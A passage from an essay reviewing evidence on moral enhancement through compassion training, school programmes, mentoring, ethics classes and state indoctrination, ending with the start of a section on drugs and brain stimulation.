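Doctors could lower the dose of a daily pill or stop it, but they could not undo embryo selection. Agar's objection is therefore strongest against permanent changes to a single trait, and a reversible drug may carry less of this risk than a bad childhood does.

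The only difference that separates all biomedical means from teaching is that a drug or genetic change may alter how strongly a person feels, but gives her no reasons and no knowledge of when to act on the feeling. Someone who took a drug to become more sympathetic would still have to learn from other people and her own mistakes whom to help and how.

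## Does compassion training change how people behave?

Supporters of contemplative training claim that people who practise compassion come to treat others better. Researchers have tested this in dozens of trials, but many were small, lasted a single session or relied on participants' self-reports. Singer's group ran the ReSource trial, which was larger and longer than most and measured what participants did with real money.

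### The ReSource trial

Böckler and colleagues followed 332 adults. Of these, 242 received training and 90 only took the tests. Each of the three training modules lasted 13 weeks. The attention module taught people to concentrate on their breath and bodily sensations. The compassion module combined loving-kindness meditation with an exercise in pairs, in which one person described a recent difficulty and something they were grateful for while the other listened without commenting. In the perspective module, people observed their own thoughts and practised seeing events from unfamiliar viewpoints, for instance by retelling a job interview as their inner "Clown" would.

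Two groups of about 80 people took all three modules over nine months. Both started with attention, then one group learned compassion before perspective and the other learned perspective first. A third group took only the compassion module. The researchers tested people at the start and again in the last weeks of each module.

| Module | Altruistic behaviour, compared with before | Altruistic behaviour, compared with untrained people | Self-reported prosociality, compared with before | Self-reported prosociality, compared with untrained people |
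|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No significant change | No significant difference | +0.21 SD | +0.27 SD |
| Compassion | +0.20 SD | +0.30 SD | +0.31 SD | +0.40 SD |
| Perspective | No significant change | No significant difference | +0.28 SD | +0.36 SD |

Only the compassion module produced a significant rise in altruistic behaviour, and no module changed people's willingness to pay to punish unfairness. The effect on altruism looks larger in the comparison with untrained people, probably because the untrained group's scores fell slightly over the same months. The estimate is also imprecise, as the published statistics are compatible with an advantage over untrained people of about 0.07 to 0.53 SD.

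One of the three trained groups, which learned compassion between the other two modules, showed no significant rise in altruism over the nine months (p = 0.53, meaning that chance alone would produce changes at least this large about half the time). This is only weak evidence against an effect, because each group was small. If compassion training raises altruism by 0.20 SD, a simple before-and-after test on 80 people would detect the change only about 43 per cent of the time. The gains from the compassion module itself did not differ significantly between the three groups.

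A bigger problem is the claim that compassion training works and the other two kinds do not. Suppose compassion training raised altruism by 0.30 SD and perspective training by 0.20 SD. In a trial of this size, the first effect could easily be significant and the second not, even though the difference between them might be due to chance. Showing that compassion training is better requires comparing the modules directly. Böckler and colleagues put those comparisons in a supplement and based their main conclusion on a comparison with untrained people. Still, the other modules offered similar retreats, teachers and company, and neither produced a significant rise in altruism.

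People described themselves as more prosocial after every module, even the one about breathing and bodily sensations. This gain grew from 0.23 SD after three months to 0.64 SD after nine. But people who reported larger gains were no more likely to have become more generous in their behaviour (the correlation between the two changes was −0.02).

The comparison with untrained people only partly controls for the wish to please the researchers. Böckler and colleagues argue that it does so because everyone took the same tests, but only the trained people had spent three months hearing that compassion was valuable. However, people eager to please would probably have both exaggerated their kindness in the questionnaires and given more away in the games. The gains on the two measures didn't go together, which makes it more likely that the change in behaviour was real.

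### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses of meditation seem to contradict each other, even though combining many trials should make them more reliable than any single one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation* (Luberto, Shinday and colleagues, 2018) found that meditation improved both self-reports and observed behaviour, even in comparison with active controls. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) were much more sceptical in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*. *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry, Hoerr and colleagues, 2020) found that it does. *The effects of loving-kindness interventions on positive and negative mental health outcomes* (2024) reported that loving-kindness programmes had no significant advantage over active controls.

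| Meta-analysis | Training | Outcomes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luberto and colleagues | 26 trials, mostly of compassion or loving-kindness meditation | Self-reports and observed behaviour | 0.40 SD for self-reports, 0.45 SD for observed behaviour |
| Kreplin and colleagues | 16 trials of several kinds of meditation | Questionnaires and behavioural tests | A correlation of 0.26, or about 0.54 SD |
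| Berry and colleagues | 29 experiments on mindfulness without ethical teaching | Behaviour only | 0.43 SD |
| *The effects of loving-kindness interventions* | 23 trials of loving-kindness programmes | Compassion, mood, mindfulness and psychological symptoms | Significant against passive controls but not against active ones |

Surprisingly, the most sceptical of these papers, by Kreplin and colleagues, reports the largest average effect. This is easy to miss because the paper gives the effect as a correlation, which converts to 0.54 SD if the groups are of equal size.

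The paper is best known for reporting that meditation increased compassion only in trials with a passive control group, such as a waiting list. But its own table shows almost the same average effect on compassion in trials with active controls, where the comparison group also had something to do (a correlation of 0.37), as in trials with passive ones (0.36).

The two results differ in their margins of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from −0.04 to 0.78 for active controls and from 0.20 to 0.79 for passive ones. The first range includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. That doesn't show the effect is zero, because the interval is wide and the size of the effect is uncertain. A direct test found almost no difference between the two kinds of trial. The interval for passive controls may contain a misprint,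 because the estimate of 0.36 is far from its middle.

Kreplin and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the two effects were similar in size, but Berry and colleagues overstate the paper's claim. They cite it as showing that meditation promoted prosociality in general only when compared with passive controls. Across all outcomes, the correlation was 0.27 in comparisons with active controls and 0.25 in comparisons with passive ones, and both were significant.

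They found that the effect on compassion was 0.42 when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, but 0.26 when someone else taught the course or participants followed written or recorded instructions. This gap could be due to chance. If it is real, authors may be better teachers, or they may convey to their students what they hope to find.

The paper's strongest criticisms concern the quality of the trials. Kreplin and colleagues graded 61 per cent of them as weak and none as strong. Almost half reported "marginally significant" results, with p-values as high as 0.14, although the usual limit for significance is 0.05. In one trial's paper, the researchers called a p-value of 0.069 marginally significant when the result favoured meditation, then called the same value non-significant on the next page when the result did not.

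Kreplin and colleagues also point out that the compassion trials relied mainly on a questionnaire about self-compassion. Someone who became gentler with themselves would therefore count as more compassionate, even if they treated other people the same as before.

The reviews disagree largely because they measured different outcomes. The 2024 review of loving-kindness programmes concerned mental health, so it cannot show whether the participants helped anyone. Berry and colleagues counted only behaviour, such as giving up a seat, comforting a stranger by email or taking revenge. They also excluded loving-kindness and compassion meditation, because people who spend weeks wishing others well can guess what the researchers want to see. They cite an experiment in which exposure to the language of loving-kindness, without any meditation, made people more sensitive to the imagined pain of others.

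This makes their result more trustworthy but less relevant to compassion training. In 72 per cent of the experiments, the training was a single session, and the researchers measured behaviour almost immediately afterwards. Seven of the 29 samples came from experiments by Berry's group. The meta-analysis is good evidence that a short mindfulness exercise can change what people do in the next hour, but it provides little evidence about their behaviour a year later.

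A later meta-analysis of 24 trials, which included programmes with and without ethical teaching, found an average effect on behaviour of 0.27 SD. It also found signs of publication bias, which inflates averages because researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. The true effect shortly after training is therefore more likely to be near 0.2 or 0.3 SD than the 0.4 or more of the earlier reviews. The ReSource result falls in the same range.

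### Do the effects carry over to ordinary life?

Economic games are a weak guide to how people behave elsewhere, so a test that participants don't recognise as a test is especially valuable. Lim, Condon and DeSteno staged one in a university corridor (*Mindfulness and Compassion*, 2015).

The researchers asked 69 students to complete 14 short sessions on an app over three weeks. Half used Headspace, which taught them mindfulness in sessions of about 12 minutes, and the others used Lumosity, which has memory and attention games. Each student then came to the laboratory, supposedly for cognitive tests, and took the last free chair in a waiting area, where two men, both actors, sat in the other chairs. A minute later, a third actor, a woman on crutches, came round the corner, winced, sighed and leaned against the wall. The two men ignored her.

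Ten of the 27 meditators (37 per cent) gave up their seat within two minutes, compared with four of the 29 students who had played memory games (14 per cent). In an earlier experiment with the same scene, 16 per cent of people on a waiting list had helped, so the comparison group was not unusually selfish. The meditators were no better than the others at recognising emotions from faces and voices, so an improved ability to read other people does not explain why they helped more.

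The result is encouraging but fragile. The difference of 23 percentage points is compatible with a true difference of 1 to 45 points. If one more student in the comparison group had stood up, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers left out six students who dropped out and seven who completed fewer than 12 sessions. The experiment therefore shows what happened among diligent students, who may differ from the rest in other ways.

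The study also tested mindfulness, since the app never mentioned compassion or loving-kindness, so the students are unlikely to have been acting as they thought the researchers wanted. But its result is hard to reconcile with the ReSource trial, in which three months of attention training produced no significant rise in altruism.

One possible explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Someone absorbed in her phone may not notice a stranger on crutches. Training her attention could make her look up, but it would not necessarily make her give more money to someone she never sees. The experiments that Berry and colleagues combined fit this explanation. Mindfulness reliably increased help for people who were suffering but did not reliably increase generosity. In the largest experiment on generosity, with 414 people, those who practised mindfulness alone donated slightly less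 than those who analysed poetry. Adding explicit ethical instruction to the mindfulness exercise increased donations.

Two trials that measured donations give little support to the idea that loving-kindness meditation, which works directly on how people feel about others, increases generosity more than training attention alone. *Loving-Kindness Meditation Effects on Well-Being and Altruism* describes an online trial in which 809 adults followed video courses in either loving-kindness meditation or light exercise. At the end, the researchers offered them £10 or $10 and the chance to give half or all of it to charity. The meditators were 3.6 times as likely as the exercisers to give half, but so few people finished that the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 15.5.

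*Is the Mind More Powerful Than the Heart?* reports a trial in which 58 people practised loving-kindness meditation, 53 reflected on the same ideas without meditating, and 92 were on a waiting list. Neither course affected donations to charity. Reflection made people more willing to help and reduced aggressive behaviour, while meditation did neither. This is one trial with many outcomes, some of which would differ by chance. But together with the experiment on ethical instruction, it suggests that some of the benefit of compassion courses may come from their ideas, which an ordinary teacher could teach.

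### Do the effects last?

Most of these studies cannot show whether any change in behaviour lasts, because the researchers stopped measuring when the training ended. The ReSource team tested some participants again 4.5 or 10 months after the programme, but Böckler and colleagues left those results for a later publication.

The best evidence that the effects last comes from a trial with teenagers. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, studied 876 pupils aged 12 to 18 in 34 classes at four Chinese secondary schools. Half the classes received eight weekly 45-minute lessons in compassion. These pupils first learned to recognise emotions and be less critical of themselves, and later practised seeing a conflict from two sides, responding to people in difficulty and discussing moral dilemmas. The other classes spent the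 same time learning breathing exercises and muscle relaxation. Both groups had 10 to 15 minutes of daily homework.

Sun combined moral behaviour, moral reasoning and moral identity in a single score. Pupils in the compassion classes gained 0.44 SD more than those in the relaxation classes by the end of the course. The difference was 0.38 SD three months later and 0.28 SD after a year, when nearly two-thirds of the initial advantage remained.

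The relaxation classes were an active control, which makes this a much better design than one with a waiting list. However, all the outcomes were self-reported, and Sun did not observe how the pupils behaved. Sun devised the moral score for this study by combining six items about helping others, six imaginary situations and eight items about the importance of being a moral person.

The compassion lessons also resembled the test. In the imaginary situations, pupils earned more points for reasons that appealed to other people's needs than for reasons of self-interest. Pupils in the compassion classes had practised giving such reasons when they discussed moral dilemmas, while those in the relaxation classes had not. A pupil could learn which answer sounds more moral and still ignore a classmate who needs help. The ReSource trial is a reason for caution here, because its participants described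 themselves more favourably whether or not their behaviour improved.

Only 59.6 per cent of the pupils were still taking part after a year. Those who stayed tended to be older, female and from better-off families. Sun recalculated the result under different assumptions about how much worse the missing pupils had done than similar pupils who stayed. Even under the most pessimistic assumption, the compassion classes kept an advantage of about 0.18 SD. Dropout alone therefore probably does not explain the result, although a more pessimistic assumption could change it.

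The size of the lasting effect is uncertain because the paper's two main analyses give different estimates. Both put the compassion classes about four points ahead at the end of the course. A year later, one gives a lead of 2.6 points, while the other implies about 3.8. The analyses also differ on how much the relaxation classes improved during the course, with estimates of 1.5 and 0.2 points. The score runs from 20 to 100, so a lead of 2.6 points averages just over a tenth of a point per five-point item.

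Sun also cites a trial with young people that found no significant advantage in empathy or cooperation for the trained group, although that group improved in some respects. In *Applied evolutionary psychology in moral education*, Zhang (2026) studied 458 Chinese university students, some of whom received eight weeks of compassion training within their moral education course. Students who said they had engaged more with the training also reported stronger intentions to behave well. This positive result adds little to the evidence, because Zhang did not assign students to the training at random, and conscientious students might rate themselves higher on both engagement and intentions.

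### Can compassion training reach millions of people?

Böckler and colleagues describe the exercises in the ReSource trial as "simple, short and non-costly" and recommend teaching compassion in schools, workplaces and health care. The exercises may be simple, but the compassion module took each participant about 70 hours, at half an hour a day plus a weekly two-hour class, not counting the three-day retreat. The pupils in Sun's trial spent six hours in class and, according to their own practice logs, about eight hours on homework.

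ReSource participants were also unusually committed. They had been warned during selection how demanding the programme would be, and fewer than 8 per cent dropped out before the nine-month tests. In the online trial of loving-kindness meditation, which anyone could follow at home, 82 per cent dropped out. If an online course raised altruistic behaviour by 0.30 SD among the 18 per cent who finished and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be about 0.05 SD. About 52 people in 100 would then score above the old average, up from 50.

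Shorter courses might keep more people, but nobody knows how short a course can be and still work. *The effects of short video app–guided loving-kindness meditation* reports that 50 employees who meditated for three minutes a day over four weeks gained more in empathy than 50 who did nothing. The researchers measured empathy with a questionnaire and gave the comparison group no alternative activity, so the trial cannot show whether three minutes a day makes people treat their colleagues better. Lim and colleagues' students needed less than three hours of meditation in total, but they were earning course credit and were emailed reminders.

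Schools avoid part of the problem, because pupils attend whether or not they are enthusiastic. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) tested mindfulness lessons in the MYRIAD trial, which included 85 British schools and 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14. About half of the schools taught ten mindfulness lessons, while the others continued their usual social and emotional education. A year later, pupils in the mindfulness schools did no better on risk of depression, social and emotional functioning or well-being.

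MYRIAD does not show that compassion training fails, because it tested mindfulness training and aimed mainly to improve mental health. The comparison schools were also already teaching pupils about emotions and relationships, which made a benefit harder to show. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* states that pupils reported the three main outcomes themselves. MYRIAD could therefore have missed a change in how they treated each other.

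But it does show that a programme with promising results in smaller studies may achieve nothing extra when ordinary schools adopt it. Sun's programme has not been tested that way. Four trained facilitators taught all 34 classes and had an hour of supervision every week. At that ratio, a country with 100,000 classes would need almost 12,000 facilitators to teach them all at the same time, and most would probably be less experienced than the four in the trial. Teaching the classes in turn would require fewer people, but each would still need training and supervision. Neither Sun's trial nor the main results of MYRIAD show whether the pupils treat their classmates any better, which a government would want to know before paying for all this.

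## Can schools change the dispositions of a whole generation?

Schools are the obvious place to attempt moral enhancement on a national scale, because most countries already require children to attend for about ten years and a government would not need to recruit volunteers. Unlike the MYRIAD team and Sun, some researchers have recorded whether pupils share, fight, lie or buy meat, and a few have studied countries that changed what a whole generation learned.

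### Lessons in character

Character education teaches virtues such as honesty and respect, while social and emotional learning teaches skills such as recognising feelings, calming down and settling quarrels. Many programmes teach both.

*Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) describes a large test of seven such programmes, paid for by the US Department of Education. Researchers assigned 84 primary schools at random to adopt a programme or carry on as usual, then followed 6,660 children from the third grade to the fifth. Children, parents and teachers reported on the children's behaviour and social skills.

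Of 60 estimates of the programmes' combined effect, two were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 0.05 threshold. Of 420 estimates for individual programmes, 16 were significant, compared with 21 expected by chance. Nine of those 16 favoured the programme and seven favoured the comparison schools.

Meta-analyses of social and emotional learning are much more favourable. The best known, by Joseph Durlak and colleagues in 2011, combined 213 studies. It found average effects of 0.57 SD on social and emotional skills and 0.24 SD on relationship skills, according to *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools*. Christina Cipriano and colleagues updated it in 2023 with *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning*, which covers 424 studies and 575,361 pupils in 53 countries. They found a much smaller overall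 effect of 0.19 SD in the short term and 0.17 SD in the long term. *Components of School-Based Interventions Stimulating Students' Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Domains* (Mertens, Deković and colleagues, 2020) found effects of 0.19 SD on outcomes such as self-esteem and 0.15 SD on outcomes such as school climate.

A gain of 0.19 SD would put about 58 pupils in 100 above the old average, up from 50. That would be worth having if it reflected better behaviour and lasted, but there are several reasons to think the averages overstate the programmes' effects.

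Who does the research can affect the results. Positive Action, one of the seven American programmes, showed no reliable benefit in the national evaluation. Yet the team that ran it in Chicago published a separate analysis of its own schools, in which pupils reported substantially less violence and bullying. The team disclosed a family financial interest in the company that sells the programme. Its analysis could still be right, and it used different measures from the national evaluation. But a meta-analysis that includes many studies by people close to a programme will probably overstate what other schools can expect from it.

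Results also depend on which outcome is measured. The largest effect in Durlak's review was on the skills the lessons taught, so the tests resembled the lessons, as they did in Sun's trial. About half of the studies in Durlak's review also used pupils' self-reports. But self-reports cannot explain the disappointing American result, because that evaluation relied on reports too.

*Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains* reports that long-term effects are modest and seem to fade, especially in adolescents, though few studies have looked for them. The American evaluation lasted three years, long enough for early enthusiasm to wear off.

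But the American evaluation probably understates what lessons can do, because the comparison schools were teaching character too. Education Week (2010) reported that 68 to 72 per cent of teachers in the programme schools used activities related to a given character goal, compared with 20 to 36 per cent in the others. With a gap of about 42 percentage points, even if such activities raised pupils' scores by 0.2 SD wherever teachers used them, the programme schools would lead by only about 0.08 SD, which is easy to miss. The evaluation shows that buying a packaged programme adds little to what American schools already do, but not that children would turn out the same if nobody taught them to behave well.

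### Mentors, classmates and practice

Three experiments changed whom children spent time with or what they practised, and measured behaviour directly. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) studied volunteer mentoring for disadvantaged German children. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* (Alan, Baysan and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons in perspective-taking at Turkish schools with many Syrian refugees. *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao, 2019) studied rich pupils in Delhi after a court forced their schools to admit poor pupils.

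| Experiment | Groups compared | Main measures | Effect | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosse and colleagues | 212 children offered a mentor for a year and 378 who were not | Sharing in dictator games, trust, mothers' ratings | +0.27 SD on the combined score | +0.22 SD two years after the mentoring |
| Alan and colleagues | 40 schools with the lessons and 40 with other activities | Logged violence, giving to an anonymous child | Violence down by over 60 per cent, 7 percentage points more children giving | End of the programme |
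| Rao | Rich pupils with and without poor classmates | Volunteering for charity, sharing in dictator games | 13 percentage points more volunteers, up from 24 per cent; 44 per cent more shared with a poor pupil | While they were still classmates |

#### A year with a mentor

In the German programme, Baloo and You, a volunteer, usually a university student, spends an afternoon a week with a primary-school child. They might cook, visit a zoo or just talk. In the trial, pairs met 23 times on average, for about 92 hours in total, at a cost of roughly €1,000 per child. The children were about eight years old and came from families with a low income, little education or a single parent.

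Only 74 per cent of the children in the mentoring group got a mentor. Kosse and colleagues counted every child in the group, with or without a mentor, to avoid comparing only the luckiest or most cooperative families with everyone else. Among children who got a mentor, the estimated effect was about 0.40 SD.

The researchers also guarded against people telling them what they wanted to hear. Mentors did not know what the tests would measure, and interviewers did not know which children had mentors. Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, but their ratings of how considerate their children were did not improve significantly. The clearest gains were in what the children shared and how far they trusted other people.

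About four years after the mentoring, the team tested whether the same children, by then about twelve, told the truth (Abeler, Falk and Kosse, 2021, *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*). Each child silently predicted a die roll, rolled the die in private and said whether the prediction had been right. A child who said yes received €2.50. Nobody could tell whether an individual child had lied, but honest children would be right only one time in six, so the team could estimate how many lied in each group from the number of yeses above that rate. An estimated 44 per cent of the mentored group lied, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

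To see how the estimate works, suppose 100 children make a prediction. About 17 will be right, and if 58 per cent of the other 83 lie, about 65 children will claim the money. If 44 per cent lie, about 53 will claim it. With 142 mentored children and 252 others, the gap of 14 percentage points is compatible with a true difference of roughly 2 to 26 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a change in secret behaviour after four years is some of the best evidence that anyone has deliberately changed a moral disposition.

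Reaching a whole generation through mentoring would be difficult. The children seem to have learned partly by example, and their mentors were unusually prosocial, scoring more than one standard deviation above the children's mothers on the researchers' questionnaires. Kosse and colleagues estimate that contact with such a role model explains about 40 per cent of the effect, although that figure depends on assumptions about what else mentoring changed. A larger programme would probably have to accept less prosocial mentors.

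Even this trial ran short of mentors, so 18 per cent of the mentoring group could not start. Mentoring 100,000 children a year would cost about €100 million, which a rich country could afford, but it would also take 100,000 volunteers every year. Baloo and You had reached just over 13,000 children in nearly two decades. However, Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2025) found in *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* that mentored children were 20 per cent more likely to enter a high-track school, and they describe their results as scalable. That may be true of a targeted programme, which could also focus on the children of the least prosocial mothers, for whom the moral benefits were greatest.

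#### Practice in taking another person's view

Children's own teachers taught the Turkish programme, so it did not need volunteers. After training, 124 teachers used stories, games and animated films for three hours a week between November and May. In one exercise, pupils read the diary of a child arriving at a new school, then another child's diary about a new friend from abroad. The materials never mentioned ethnicity. Comparison schools used the same hours for subjects such as hygiene, the environment and art, so they were an active control.

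The fall in violence is the most impressive figure, but also the most doubtful. It comes from school logs of serious incidents over ten days. Pupils' reports of being bullied did not fall significantly, and teachers' grades for conduct did not improve. We can't tell from the logs alone whether the lessons prevented serious fights without affecting everyday teasing, or whether staff logged fewer fights because they knew their school was running a peace programme.

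The results of the games with real rewards do not depend on the logs. Children who took the lessons were more likely to give something to an anonymous child, and the increase was larger (10 percentage points) when they learned that the child was a refugee. They were also more trusting and more likely to repay trust. Within their own classes, they collectively earned about 5 per cent more from the games than untrained children did, so Douglas's worry that good people might invite exploitation was not borne out there. Children benefit from being more trusting when their classmates become more trustworthy at the same time, which is an advantage of teaching a whole class together.

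The results are surprising because adults who practised perspective-taking in the ReSource trial did not become significantly more generous. Children may be easier to influence than adults, and the Turkish pupils practised on classmates they saw every day. Their new habits may have depended on that setting. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey*, researchers were collecting follow-up data to see whether the effects lasted once pupils moved to middle school and met new classmates.

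#### Rich and poor in the same classroom

In 2007, after pressure from the city's High Court, Delhi's government ordered private schools on subsidised public land to give 20 per cent of their places to poor children free of charge. The aim was not to make rich children kinder. The rule covered only new admissions, nearly all in preschool, so a few years later the younger pupils at an elite school had poor classmates and the older ones did not.

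Comparing only those two groups would be misleading, because children's generosity changes with age, so Rao also looked at four elite schools that the rule did not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 37 per cent of younger pupils and 26 per cent of older pupils volunteer in the mixed schools, so the younger pupils are 11 points ahead. In the exempt schools, the figures are 22 and 24 per cent, so the younger pupils are 2 points behind. The estimated effect of having poor classmates is therefore 11 plus 2, or 13 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between schools and ordinary differences between ages, but it assumes that the age gap would have been the same in both kinds of school without the reform. Two schools that adopted the rule a year late provided a check, because volunteering there rose only in the youngest year group.

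The volunteers gave up two weekend afternoons to make greeting cards for charity. In the dictator games, rich pupils with poor classmates also shared 24 per cent more with other rich children, so they had not simply learned to pity the poor. When picking partners for a relay race, rich pupils with poor classmates were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a slower rich child over a faster poor one.

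Personal contact seems to have mattered more than anything the schools taught about poverty. In ten of the 17 schools, teachers assigned study groups alphabetically by first name, so whether a rich child worked with a poor one depended largely on their names. Having a poor study partner accounted for 38 per cent of the increase in generosity towards the poor, and 70 per cent of the increase in willingness to spend an afternoon playing with poor children.

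On the downside, rich pupils' English scores fell by about 0.17 SD, although the estimate is imprecise, and the share of them whom teachers reported for swearing rose by 7 percentage points. The evidence comes from only 17 schools, where most of the rich families were in the city's top 5 per cent. Rao could not measure what happened to the poor children's attitudes, or whether the rich ones stayed generous after leaving school.

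### Can a good argument change behaviour?

Harris expects moral improvement to come mainly from better reasoning. If he is right, an ethics class should change what students do.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested this with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (This is the philosopher Peter Singer, not the neuroscientist behind the ReSource trial.) Half of the students read an article arguing against eating meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The others did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then checked receipts from campus restaurants. Before the class, 52 per cent of larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

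This design is strong because the comparison group also had an ethics class, and the study looked at what students bought for lunch rather than their answers on a test. A second study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had a similar result but was weaker. It had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students who took the class, and it compared them with students who had not taken it, without randomly assigning students to the two groups.

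In that second study, 39 per cent of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. But Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports that the share ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81 per cent in others, and that teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. Classmates may have influenced students as much as the argument did. Everyone had read the same article, and such wide variation would be surprising, even in small groups, if the argument alone had persuaded them.

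A separate experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues suggests that such changes can last. Students who heard a talk about meat, climate change and health bought less meat for the next three years. The talk gave selfish reasons as well as moral ones, so the result does not show how long the effect of a purely moral argument would last.

If moral reasoning reliably improved behaviour, people who do it for a living should behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) by comparing American ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists considered it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of the rest. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33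 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest. Ethicists were also no more likely to vote or to answer students' emails.

Because this comparison is not an experiment, it can't rule out that people who struggle to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and that studying it could have improved them only to average. The more likely explanation is that ethicists study many subjects, know the counterarguments and are as good as anyone at finding exceptions for themselves, whereas the students had one clear argument, a specific thing to stop buying and friends who were discussing the same question that week.

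A class can therefore change a particular choice. Nobody has shown that a student who gives up burgers after reading about factory farms also becomes more honest, or kinder to her flatmates. Her beliefs about animals have changed, but she may be no more disposed to act on her beliefs than she was before.

### When a government changes what everyone learns

Researchers can't assign half of a country's children to a different national curriculum, but governments sometimes change what schools teach so abruptly that people born a few years apart receive very different educations.

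The starkest case is Nazi Germany. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of Germans' attitudes towards Jews. Hostility was higher among people who grew up under the Nazis than among those who had grown up before Hitler took power in 1933 or who started school after the regime's defeat. A tendency to become more prejudiced with age can't explain this, because it would have made the oldest people the most hostile. The share of committed anti-Semites in the generation that grew up under the Nazis was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole.

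The first survey took place half a century after the regime fell. The respondents had lived most of their lives in countries that officially condemned what they had learned as children, and some must have hidden their views from the interviewers. No programme discussed in this section has shown an effect that lasted nearly as long.

Schools were not the only possible cause of the increase, because the same children heard the same message in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and at the cinema. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which suggests that propaganda worked best on children who heard something similar at home. German mentoring, by contrast, helped children most when they got the least support at home.

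China provides a cleaner test of schooling itself. Between 2004 and 2010, its provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years, as part of a reform that openly aimed to shape students' political views. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students and used the same method as Rao. They compared the first students in each province to use the new books with students one year ahead, who had used the old ones. In provinces that had not yet changed, students a year apart took the same course, so the difference between them measures the effect of being a year older. Because provinces switched in different years, a nationwide event in a single year, such as the Beijing Olympics, is unlikely to explain the result.

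Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, viewed China's political system as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Some may have been giving safe answers, but students taught from the old books had the same reason to do so. Evidence that the new books also changed students' behaviour was mixed. The sample was also unusual, since students get into Peking University by mastering their textbooks.

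### Dispositions or beliefs?

The Chinese textbooks seem mainly to have changed students' beliefs. A student may trust officials more because she has read a favourable account of how they govern, and might trust them less after meeting a corrupt one. Neither change would suggest that she had become more or less caring.

The German case is harder to classify. Hatred of Jews rested on false beliefs, but the hostility remained decades after those beliefs had been publicly discredited. It had become a disposition, though one aimed at a particular group. The surveys do not show that this generation was crueller in general. Nazi schooling also praised sacrifice for the German people, so it might have strengthened parochial altruism and could have looked like a success on a test that measured only generosity to fellow Germans.

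Mentoring and mixed classrooms come closer to changing general moral dispositions. Mentored children shared more with strangers at eight or nine and lied less at twelve, in tests that had little in common with mentoring activities such as baking or visiting the zoo. Rich pupils in mixed classrooms in Delhi became more generous to other rich children as well as to poor ones. In both cases, children spent many hours with people they would not otherwise have met, without anyone having to tell them what to believe about those people.

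The clearest evidence of change across a whole country comes from governments trying to indoctrinate children. This is partly because a dictatorship can put the same message in every textbook, youth club and newspaper and punish anyone who contradicts it. A school in a free country competes with parents, churches, friends and the internet, and most people would not want to remove that competition even for a good cause. Tools that could change a whole generation for the better would serve a bad cause equally well, so the safeguards on any national programme matter at least as much as its lessons.

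But part of the explanation is also that researchers look for sudden changes in the curriculum, which produce sharp differences between people of nearly the same age. Authoritarian governments are especially able to impose such changes. If schools in a democracy became slightly better at teaching kindness every year for 50 years, there would be no sharp break between age groups, and researchers could not separate the schools' effect from those of rising wealth or smaller families. The lack of a clear national success is therefore weak evidence that ordinary moral education fails.

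The German surveys also show that Germans born after the Nazi period were much less anti-Semitic than those who had grown up in it, even though many had parents from that generation. Their schools may be part of the reason, along with the courts, the press and the shock of defeat.

India may eventually provide a better test. Its Right to Education Act extended Delhi's policy to private schools across the country. Many of these schools choose their poor pupils by lottery, so researchers can compare children who won a place with children who lost. The first rich children in Delhi to have poor classmates entered preschool in 2007 and are now in their early twenties, so researchers could now find out whether they still volunteer, whom they befriend and how they vote.

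## Can drugs or brain stimulation change moral dispositions?

Since 2005, researchers have tested whether drugs and brain stimulation make people more trusting, more generous or less willing to cause harm. A nasal spray or an electric current can act on the brain within an hour, whereas the mentored children in Germany shared more after a year of weekly afternoons with a volunteer.

In 2017 the philosopher Veljko Dubljević and the ethicist Eric Racine reviewed four types of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation. The table follows the summary in NC State's *Study: 'Moral Enhancement' Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise* (2017). "Utilitarian" here means willing to harm one person to save several.

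| Intervention | Reported or hoped-for effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin, a hormone | More trust | Only towards one's own group, and sometimes less cooperation with outsiders |
| SSRIs, a class of antidepressants | Less aggression | Serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide |
| Amphetamines | More motivation to act | More motivation for bad actions too, and a risk of addiction |
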